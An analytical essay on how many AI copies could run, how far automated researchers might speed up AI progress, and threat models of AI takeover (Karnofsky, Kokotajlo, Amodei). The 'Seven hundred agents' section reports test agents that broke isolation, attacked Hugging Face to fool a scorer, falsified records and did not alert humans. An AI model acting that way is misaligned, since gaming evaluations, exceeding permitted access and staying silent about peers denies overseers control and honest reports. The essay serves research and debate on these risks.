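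| Training run | Operations | Copies for a year, at 10¹⁴ a second | Copies for a year, at 10¹⁵ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| Largest models of 2026 (estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 410,000 | 41,000 |
| Largest models of 2028 (forecast) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 million | 630,000 |
| Karnofsky's assumption for 2036 | 10³⁰ | 320 million | 32 million |

If a training run in 2026 had produced a human-level model, the computing power used for that run could have supported as many copies of the model as there are people in a city, not a large country. The more computing power it takes to train the first human-level model, the more copies its makers can run afterwards, so there would be fewer copies if the model arrived early.

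Epoch AI finds that training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030, though the number of chips would also have to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 chips. Even at full capacity, all of them together would take about 19 months to complete Karnofsky's training run.

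But a company can use far more hardware than it needed for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using a tenth or a little more of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A tenth of 20 million H100s could run 20 million copies at once using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, or 2 million using the central estimate.

Those figures assume that a human-level AI needs about as many operations as a brain. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed instead uses existing models to estimate that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, the chips installed by the end of 2024 could match 8 million people working at once, compared with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide. Twenty million H100s would match 40 million people. Chips run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so those 20 million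 H100s would do as much work in a year as some 175 million employees.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates about 7 million, based on the number of tokens that the company's models process in a day. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million copies of an AI model at 50 times human speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a "country of geniuses" of the same size.

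Milkweed's figure and Epoch's 7 million cover only tasks that models could already do, whereas Karnofsky's argument is about systems with all the skills of a remote worker. Seven million AI workers that can each do only part of a job are not equivalent to a population of seven million people. The first AI with all those skills may also have to reason at great length about every task, which would use more computing power and reduce the number of copies that could run.

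### Are hundreds of millions useful, or necessary?

One critic, who worked through Karnofsky's scenario later in 2022, doubted that anyone could put so many copies to use. If the manager of a commodity trading firm suddenly had a million new staff, somebody would have to decide what each of them did, in what order, and who reported to whom. If the staff designed products, other people would still have to build prototypes, run trials, get regulatory approval and find customers. The critic allowed that scientific research might be easier to divide up, and that AI systems could manage each other.

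The critic also expects governments to take charge of AI. A country that believed its rival was about to build human-level AI would probably use its own for weapons and surveillance before general research, and put it in heavily protected sites. The AI systems in Karnofsky's argument need a place where nobody can shut them down, and a government in an arms race might give them one.

Despite these doubts, the critic finds the conclusion plausible and doesn't think it depends on there being hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky similarly argues that even if people deliberately ran only a few human-level systems, the world would still be full of computers that could run more. Shulman compares this to dry tinder waiting for sparks. So the size of the first population matters less than whether people can keep it from growing.

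Karnofsky deliberately leaves out why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity. He asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building systems that cooperate to do so, and promises to discuss motives elsewhere. He thinks the conclusion is alarming even without an explanation of motives, because hardly anything else on Earth could end civilisation if it tried.

The people who operate the world's nuclear weapons are another candidate, since they might be able to end civilisation if they all set out to. Most of us feel safe because they have no wish to do so and no one person can launch much alone. Capability alone is still a good reason to take precautions, as governments do with these weapons.

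Karnofsky also has to assume that nobody stops the AI systems in time. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see that enough others will join. Until then, the AI systems in his scenario mostly behave well and let people build more of them. He expects a few to get caught misbehaving, but doesn't expect this to persuade the world to give up AI.

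He also isn't reassured that many companies and countries would have their own AI. A balance of power between them protects people only if each AI system stays loyal to its owner. If the systems prefer to side with each other, the outcome depends on the total strength of AI compared with that of humanity.

### Five hundred men and an empire

Some historical evidence suggests that a small force can beat a large one. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) points to three conquests within a few decades. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down an empire of several million people in two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from opponents who had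 more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes from the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro that an AI would not need overwhelming technology or a large share of the world's resources to take over. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, but no weapon that made them invincible. He thinks they were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience with similar conquests. They were also divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men eventually fought each other.

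In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. So the case shows that 500 people can sometimes end up in charge of a war between much larger groups, not that they can beat several million. Kokotajlo draws the same lesson for AI, and suggests picturing people with AI advisers fighting other people, with the advisers in control by the end.

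Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed their emperor and his heir, and set off a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease made the empires 90 per cent weaker, they were still vastly stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards, and that no plague helped Afonso. But a state that loses most of its people may be left with much less than a tenth of its strength, because the losses can destroy its chain of command. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books.

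Kokotajlo's sample is also a problem, because he had two examples, then looked for a third and found Afonso. He argues that three such successes from one corner of Europe can't be a coincidence and that the conquistadors had few failures, but he gives no count of the failures.

titotal's objection to the alien story applies here too, since AI companies can study earlier systems and shut them down, and the Aztecs could do neither with Cortés. The comparison does weaken one reassuring idea, that an AI would need more power than everyone else combined before it could start. It gives no estimate of how often a small force succeeds.

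### Seven hundred agents

An incident in July 2026 provided evidence on whether copies would act together. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation nonprofit METR sent three investigators to OpenAI, including Cotra, whose report had supplied Karnofsky's figures. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

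The agents' apparent willingness to join the attack depends on which ones are counted. The 700 were 58 per cent of those that used the main message board. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the board's users were at most about 6 per cent of the total. They were not a random sample, since many had come to the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. METR studied only agents that used the board, so its figures don't show what the rest would have done.

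The agents had a strong reason to cooperate because they faced the same obstacle. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool this scorer. Despite their numbers and cooperation, the agents showed poor judgement, as hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up.

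Their cooperation went further than sharing tips. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed on rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps. Several ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, to get information for the group. Many of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but one agreed to give up a very large remaining budget. The agents also failed at times, overwriting each other's work, accidentally impersonating each other, and in one case allowing only 40 seconds for objections.

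About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, which fits Shulman's expectation that copies would be unusually cohesive. The rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so cooperation did not require identical copies. Both models came from the same company and were working on the same kind of task, so the attack is a weak test of Karnofsky's claim that AI systems belonging to rivals would side with each other.

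The transcripts give more reason to worry that copies would not report each other. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. A third reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

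People eventually stopped the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, five days after the main message board started. Most had already stopped running by then, for reasons METR could not determine. OpenAI had an earlier warning. Agents had been leaving each other messages in June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. The company investigated, wiped the old messages and restarted its tests three days later, but new agents soon found each other too.

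METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was describing, and might have misled them without their noticing. The broad facts, such as the number of messages, are more reliable than its judgements about why the agents acted as they did.

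Karnofsky's copies share a long-term aim and hide it until they can win. METR found nothing like that. The agents' aim was to pass a test. They tried hard to falsify their own records to fool the scorer, but they rarely considered hiding from people and left their reasoning in plain view. The incident shows that copies can organise themselves on a large scale without anyone planning it. Copies that also acquired a lasting aim could use the same ability.

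Cotra is more pessimistic in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She thinks the agents could easily have deceived people if they had focused on it, and she expected that within another six months AI would be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group might then shape later models to serve its own interests, which is one way a short-lived aim could last.

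A reader of Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, and thought the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, which communicating and hiding information helped them do. This explains most of what they did, but it fits less well with the agents that risked their own tasks for others, particularly the one that still had a large budget. A test with agents whose tasks were solvable and unrelated would help settle the matter, because they would have no common obstacle to give them a reason to cooperate.

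## Slow, normal and automated companies: how much faster AI research would go

Hanson and Shulman had no data on how much a company could speed up its own research by copying its researchers. AI companies now face a similar question, since their models do a growing share of the research and development (R&D) for the next model. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland first ask what an AI company would lose if its researchers were much slower, and then what it would gain if they were much faster.

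They imagine three companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100-years. One H100-year is the work a single H100 chip does in a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median for a leading AI company | Mixed | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
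| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now, with about 300 experienced people and thousands of newer ones. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over the research. It has 10 million chips for one calendar year, but its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. To them, the year lasts 50 years and the chips seem 50 times slower, so the table lists 200,000 chips.

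The factor of 50 is less extreme than it looks. It matches the AI 2027 forecast, and it includes a factor of three for working around the clock and a further gain from better coordination. The automated researchers therefore need to think at most 17 times as fast as people, which is about how much faster current models write than people speak.

Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, which means it would make at least ten times as much progress over the full year. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp changes speed by the same factor of 50 as going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp, and it adds far more staff than SlowCorp loses. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, making at least ten years of progress on algorithms in one year. Greenblatt's best guess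 is a factor of 20.

SlowCorp has about 15 person-years of labour, NormalCorp 4,000 and AutomatedCorp 10 million. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster, has to explain why losing labour would slow research so much more than adding labour would speed it up.

### Slow aliens with the same chips

Greenblatt and Lifland defend the symmetry between the two steps by imagining aliens who have chips as good as ours but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. NormalCorp would look to these aliens roughly as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they might argue that such fast researchers would be wasted without more chips. If we think the aliens are wrong about NormalCorp, we need a reason to believe the same argument about AutomatedCorp.

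This is an argument from ignorance, so it weakens as we learn more about our own position. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a detailed understanding of AI research could show that returns to labour fall off at about our level. They doubt that anyone could be confident of this without experiments that vary the amount of labour. General comparisons with other industries wouldn't help, because the aliens could make the same comparisons.

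But a company can see which input it is short of. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and many would sit idle because nobody would have time to plan experiments for them. If researchers at a real company have more good ideas than they have chips to test, they are not in the aliens' position.

### Where the two steps differ

Adding people to a project usually brings less and less benefit, so Greenblatt and Lifland made the changes in staff unequal. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's workforce, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. Suppose the value of a workforce rises with its size to the power 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people, but only to the power 0.3 above that. Then the two changes are worth about the same:

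5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

A reader of the post still worried that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt replied that the most pessimistic exponent he had heard of was about 0.4. At that value, the extra workers would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, on top of the 50-fold increase in actual speed.

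The steps are also unequal because people need time to get into a problem. A year is therefore worth more than 52 separate weeks, which may be partly why SlowCorp looks hopeless. The post suggests giving it two weeks instead. Fifty years might also be worth more than 50 times one year, though Greenblatt concedes that cutting a year to a week is probably the harsher change.

SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gets many more researchers as good as NormalCorp's best. If a few people supply most of the important ideas, losing them slows research more than adding others like them speeds it up. Greenblatt could have evened this out by giving AutomatedCorp some superhuman researchers, but he wanted to keep to abilities that readers can picture.

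The most serious difference between the slow and automated companies is that losing researchers may hurt progress much more than adding them helps. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps, because the farmer still has the same land. If researchers are like water and compute is like land, SlowCorp would be much slower than a normal company, but AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster. A company that divides its money sensibly between salaries and chips would be near the point where it needs more of both to speed up.

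How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute. The standard formula, which Demirer and colleagues also used for software, is

Y = (0.55 L^ρ + 0.45 C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is the rate of progress on algorithms, *L* is labour, *C* is compute for experiments, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is one, the formula becomes L^0.55 × C^0.45. Greenblatt uses that version, with those weights, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A 50-fold change in speed and a roughly threefold change from staff numbers give a 160-fold change in labour, leaving quality aside. With compute fixed, the results are as follows:

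| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Step down divides progress by | Step up multiplies progress by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 |

The steps are symmetric only when σ is one. When σ is below one, SlowCorp does terribly and AutomatedCorp gains little, as in the wheat example. So we can't infer how well AutomatedCorp would do from how badly SlowCorp would do. The inference can even be backwards, since in this table AutomatedCorp is slowest in the same case where SlowCorp does worst.

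The judgement about SlowCorp is more useful if σ is close to one and the doubt is about how much weight labour should have. Greenblatt considers weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these give a factor of about 5 to 35 for both steps. In that case, a bigger loss at SlowCorp implies a bigger gain at AutomatedCorp. He also warns that the formula may fail for changes much larger than 30-fold, and AutomatedCorp's change is well beyond that.

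Greenblatt has two replies to the wheat example. First, the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the influential image-recognition model AlexNet came out, and 2025. He argues that if labour and compute worked together only in a narrow range of proportions, that growth would have taken the field out of the range long ago. He also notes that companies can't buy much faster or better employees at any price, so there is no reason to think their current mix of labour and compute is close to perfectly balanced.

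### Too few experiments near the frontier

In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, several readers thought the ten-million-fold growth was the wrong thing to count. One argued that the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with compute, so a company today can't necessarily run more of these experiments than one in 2012 could.

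Under Greenblatt's own assumptions, large experiments would be scarce. He supposes that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its chips to run its AI researchers, which leaves 8 million H100-years for experiments, or about 2.5 × 10²⁹ operations at full capacity. He imagines that training the AI researchers took about 10²⁸ operations. AutomatedCorp could therefore run 25 experiments at that scale, or 2,500 at a hundredth of it. With 200,000 researchers, it would have one of the smaller experiments for every 80 of them, over what would feel to them like 50 years.

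AutomatedCorp could run many more small experiments. Greenblatt assumes that better algorithms would let it train a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with 5 × 10²² operations. It could train 5 million such models, or 25 per researcher. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

One reader guessed that companies usually test a new method at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final run before they trust it. The discussion quotes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who said that researchers have long lists of ideas and that choosing among them is the hard part. Some changes that help a small model hurt a large one. This is consistent with researchers having to wait for chips, although better judgement about which ideas to test would save compute.

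Greenblatt found it implausible that results would stop carrying over to larger models when the experiments were small only by the standards of the day. Taken to its extreme, the objection implies that no past progress on algorithms matters for future AI, yet people still use the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The critic agreed that old gains accumulate but thought new ones needed ever larger experiments. He doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019.

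AutomatedCorp could also build smaller models. Greenblatt suggests training runs of about 10²⁵ operations, a thousandth of the size, so that many experiments could be close to full scale. He estimates that the company would lose a little over four years of progress on algorithms, which it could recover in a few months if it moved 20 times as fast. The critic thought this was plausible. It does assume the smaller models are large enough to show the effects the researchers are looking for.

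Another reader pictured AutomatedCorp's staff as people with more time to think between experiments, and suspected that the extra thinking would help little, because researchers learn which ideas are promising mostly by seeing how experiments turn out. If that is right, AutomatedCorp's staff do 50 years of thinking with only about a year's worth of the experience that makes it useful.

### Companies adapted to their chips

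SlowCorp is also at a disadvantage because nobody has ever had to run an AI company that way. A large training run normally takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one by the usual methods. One reader pointed out that if companies had always had so many chips and so little time, they would have developed different methods. They would have split training across far more chips, automated the search for good settings, and probably turned sooner to methods that give a model more compute while it answers.

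Some of SlowCorp's loss therefore comes from unfamiliar conditions. AutomatedCorp gets no matching gain, because its conditions are unfamiliar too, though it has plenty of labour for adapting to them. We should compare against a SlowCorp that has always been slow, which would do better than the one people first imagine. The reader who raised this point couldn't picture such a company well enough to have any intuition about it.

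A different reader changed SlowCorp's schedule. The company now has 200,000 chips for 50 years, like AutomatedCorp, but its staff work only one four-hour session a year. The sessions add up to about one week of round-the-clock work, and total compute is unchanged. This SlowCorp seems much more capable because its chips can finish long training runs between sessions. Much of the original's apparent weakness came from squeezing a year's computing into a week rather than from having slow researchers.

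Greenblatt had already asked readers to ignore this problem, and suggested imagining that SlowCorp's chips are magically 50 times faster. The reader accepted the rule but couldn't stop the intuition from returning. By Hofstadter's test, this counts against the guess that SlowCorp loses a factor of ten, because a supposedly irrelevant detail has a large effect on that guess.

### Measured speedups at Anthropic

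AI companies have begun to run a mild version of the experiment by giving researchers AI models that do part of their work. Greenblatt measures the effect as *serial labour acceleration*, which is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. Doing 90 per cent of the work with AI does not imply a tenfold acceleration, because much of that work may be easy or not worth doing.

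In April 2026, Anthropic reported that staff put their productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview at about four times. Greenblatt's own guess was 1.55 times. Even a true factor of four would speed up work on algorithms only about 2.1 times on his formula, since 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so progress as a whole would speed up by

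(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

To double the pace of AI progress, Anthropic's staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a note he presents as his own opinion, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked out what the increase might mean for research (Kwa 2026). If people used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine as in Greenblatt's formula, producing eight times as much code would make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

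Kwa's estimate barely changes with how easily coding and other work substitute for each other. If they substitute poorly, researchers would spend the time AI saves on other work, so total code could have risen eightfold only if AI had sped up coding enormously. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast, and the overall gain would still be about 2.75. With an elasticity of 0.3, coding would be 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5 per cent of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible.

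AI code may also be longer than human code that does the same job. Adjusting for this with a rough figure from an older experiment lowers the gain to about two. Kwa settles on 2.5, which would speed up overall AI progress about 1.4 times on Greenblatt's formula. This evidence concerns how coding substitutes for other human work, not how well labour of any kind substitutes for compute.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of progress. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

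The doubling is uncertain. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent.

Even so, a real doubling would imply a large gain in labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that gain at about tenfold. She reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace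 takes still more labour. She pictures each Anthropic researcher living in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for every day outside.

Branwen's time chamber has thus become a way to describe a measurement, but the tenfold figure is inferred from a formula. The only direct observations are informal reports by Anthropic staff, which put it at about 12 times. The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

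On Greenblatt's formula, doubling AI progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. That takes 5.3 times the labour if research compute stays on its old trend, but only three times if research compute is twice the trend level. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection concerns compute used for experiments, so both could be right.

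The answer also matters for the wheat example. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could speed up work on algorithms more than about 2.2 times unless research compute also grew. If Anthropic reached 2.5 times without extra compute, that would be good evidence against such a severe bottleneck, but the bottleneck could still exist if Anthropic needed a lot of extra compute to get there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute, and a longer series of these figures would help show which of these happened.

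*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). But this finding covers only a small part of the distance to AutomatedCorp. Effective labour at Anthropic has grown perhaps three- to tenfold, compared with 160-fold in the thought experiment, and a shortage of experiments could become a bottleneck anywhere between the two.

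### Whether the acceleration would last

A company that moves 20 times as fast on its first automated day may make less than 20 years of progress in a year, because ideas may run out faster than AI improves. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that even with poor returns, an initial speedup of more than 20 would probably give at least three years of overall AI progress within one year. In the comments, Greenblatt adds that anyone who expects a speedup above 15 should think a software intelligence explosion is likely, meaning that AI keeps improving itself by finding better algorithms, without needing more chips.

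A simple model shows what this depends on. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms, so that doubling *A* doubles the AI labour a fixed set of chips can provide. Treat that labour as extra speed, and suppose that ideas get harder to find in proportion to *A* to the power *b*. With fixed compute for experiments, Greenblatt's weights give a growth rate *g* of

g ∝ A^0.55 / A^b = A^(0.55 − b)

Progress speeds up if *b* is less than 0.55 and fades if it is more. But better algorithms may also reduce the resources each experiment needs. If the gains carry over fully to experiments, research effort rises in proportion to *A* itself, and progress speeds up as long as *b* is less than one. The dispute about experiments near the frontier therefore affects both whether an explosion happens and how fast it starts.

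METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) said AI agents might match human researchers on difficult months-long projects in under a decade. By November 2026, some estimates were much shorter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

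Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI models solved hard problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, without founding new theories. Mathematicians care about theories, but AI companies mostly care about whether a method works, so Patel thinks the same abilities will be even more useful to them. He reports Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. He also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

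The comparison with mathematics overlooks how much more computing a failed attempt can take in AI research. OpenAI's model could attempt about 4,000 open problems because a failed proof wastes only a few hours of computing. Testing an idea for training AI at a hundredth of the scale of a 10²⁸-operation run takes more than 3,000 H100-years, whether or not the idea works. AI research will resemble mathematics in this respect only to the extent that small experiments are informative.

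Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Patel about the feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the evidence isn't enough to be confident that AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data. He puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo, who took the other side, puts it above 50 per cent and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

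Patel and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether AI's present weaknesses would persist once AI research is automated. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to fix such problems fairly quickly. If that takes many large experiments, it could be slow even for AutomatedCorp. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he and Kokotajlo agree that even a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 means the world needs a plan for it.

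## A country of geniuses in a datacenter

AutomatedCorp's researchers work only on improving AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines minds at least as able as these researchers working on everything else too, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the image in October 2024 to estimate how much good advanced AI could do, and again in January 2026 to explain how dangerous the same AI would be.

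The phrase sums up a definition in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei describes an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, enough to prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels. It has every interface a remote worker has, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and internet access, and it uses them better than the most capable humans. It can work alone for days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which work separately or as a team and take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

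Most of the earlier thought experiments change only the speed or the number of minds. Amodei also raises their quality, and listeners can still picture the result because everyone has some idea of what a Nobel laureate can do. The speed and number he describes are already close to reality, but it is doubtful that the models are geniuses. Current models write tens of times as fast as people do, and Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone.

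### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such a country could do. On one, it would transform the world within days. On the other, progress depends so heavily on data and social factors that extra intelligence would add very little. He looks for the truth in between by borrowing an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he suggests asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else the task needs. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI:

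| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, so developing a cancer cure may take some minimum time |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that attract one another can move chaotically, so nobody can predict their paths far ahead |
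| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials, and regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable |

Kevin Kelly raised the first two limits against "thinkism". Chaos is different because better data help so little. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting point a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days, because errors grow roughly a thousandfold in ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

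Amodei expects these limits, except the laws of physics, to loosen. AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, design the larger accelerator that physicists need, or help to reform clinical trials. He therefore expects the country of geniuses to be badly held up at first and gradually find ways around its obstacles, and he thinks the important question is how fast that happens.

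### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei, a former biologist, makes his most specific claim about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, that are made about once a year. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

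Amodei gives several reasons for thinking AI could speed up major discoveries in biology. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long series of experiments. Many discoveries also came later than they had to. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began with little money or as afterthoughts. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

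These are reasonable grounds for expecting a large speedup, but like the example of hot-air balloons in *Think Twice*, they come from looking back at successes. A list of breakthroughs also leaves out talented people's scrappy projects that failed.

Even if Amodei is right about the discoveries, his overall forecast needs more. He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is ten times the usual rate. If major discoveries supply half of all progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues as before, the rate becomes

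(0.5 × 10) + 0.5 = 5.5

or a little over half of what he forecasts. The rest of biology would have to speed up tenfold too. Amodei thinks it mostly follows from the big discoveries, but some of what follows is slow. Suppose a new medicine takes five years in the laboratory and eight in trials. If the laboratory work goes ten times as fast, patients get the medicine after eight and a half years instead of 13. From then on, new medicines could arrive ten times as often, provided there are enough hospitals and volunteers to test them all.

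### The country as a threat

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which repeats the definition and then asks readers to take the image literally. Around 2027, 50 million people appear somewhere in the world, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. The reader is the national security adviser of a major state and has to decide what to worry about. Amodei gives five answers, which ask different things of the AI:

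| Worry | What might happen | What the AI has to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The country dominates the world by force or influence | It has harmful aims of its own |
| Misuse for destruction | Terrorists use its people to do far more damage | It obeys terrorists |
| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator or a company uses it to gain control | It obeys whoever runs it |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment, or extreme concentration of wealth | It does its work well |
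| Indirect effects | New technology changes the world too fast for societies to stay stable | It does its work well |

Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives. This matters most for the worry about autonomy, since the other dangers need only an AI that does what someone tells it to. On autonomy, he concludes, much as Karnofsky did about his population of remote workers, that the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he spends much of the essay on whether it would. The best objection he can find to its ability to take over is that the geniuses have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of machines such as self-driving cars, or build robots, and that people already do plenty of work for employers they have never met.

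The speed of the country is hard to pin down. Amodei writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, and then gives the country ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. His own definition, a page earlier, has 10 to 100 times. The choice matters a great deal:

50 million × 10 = 500 million

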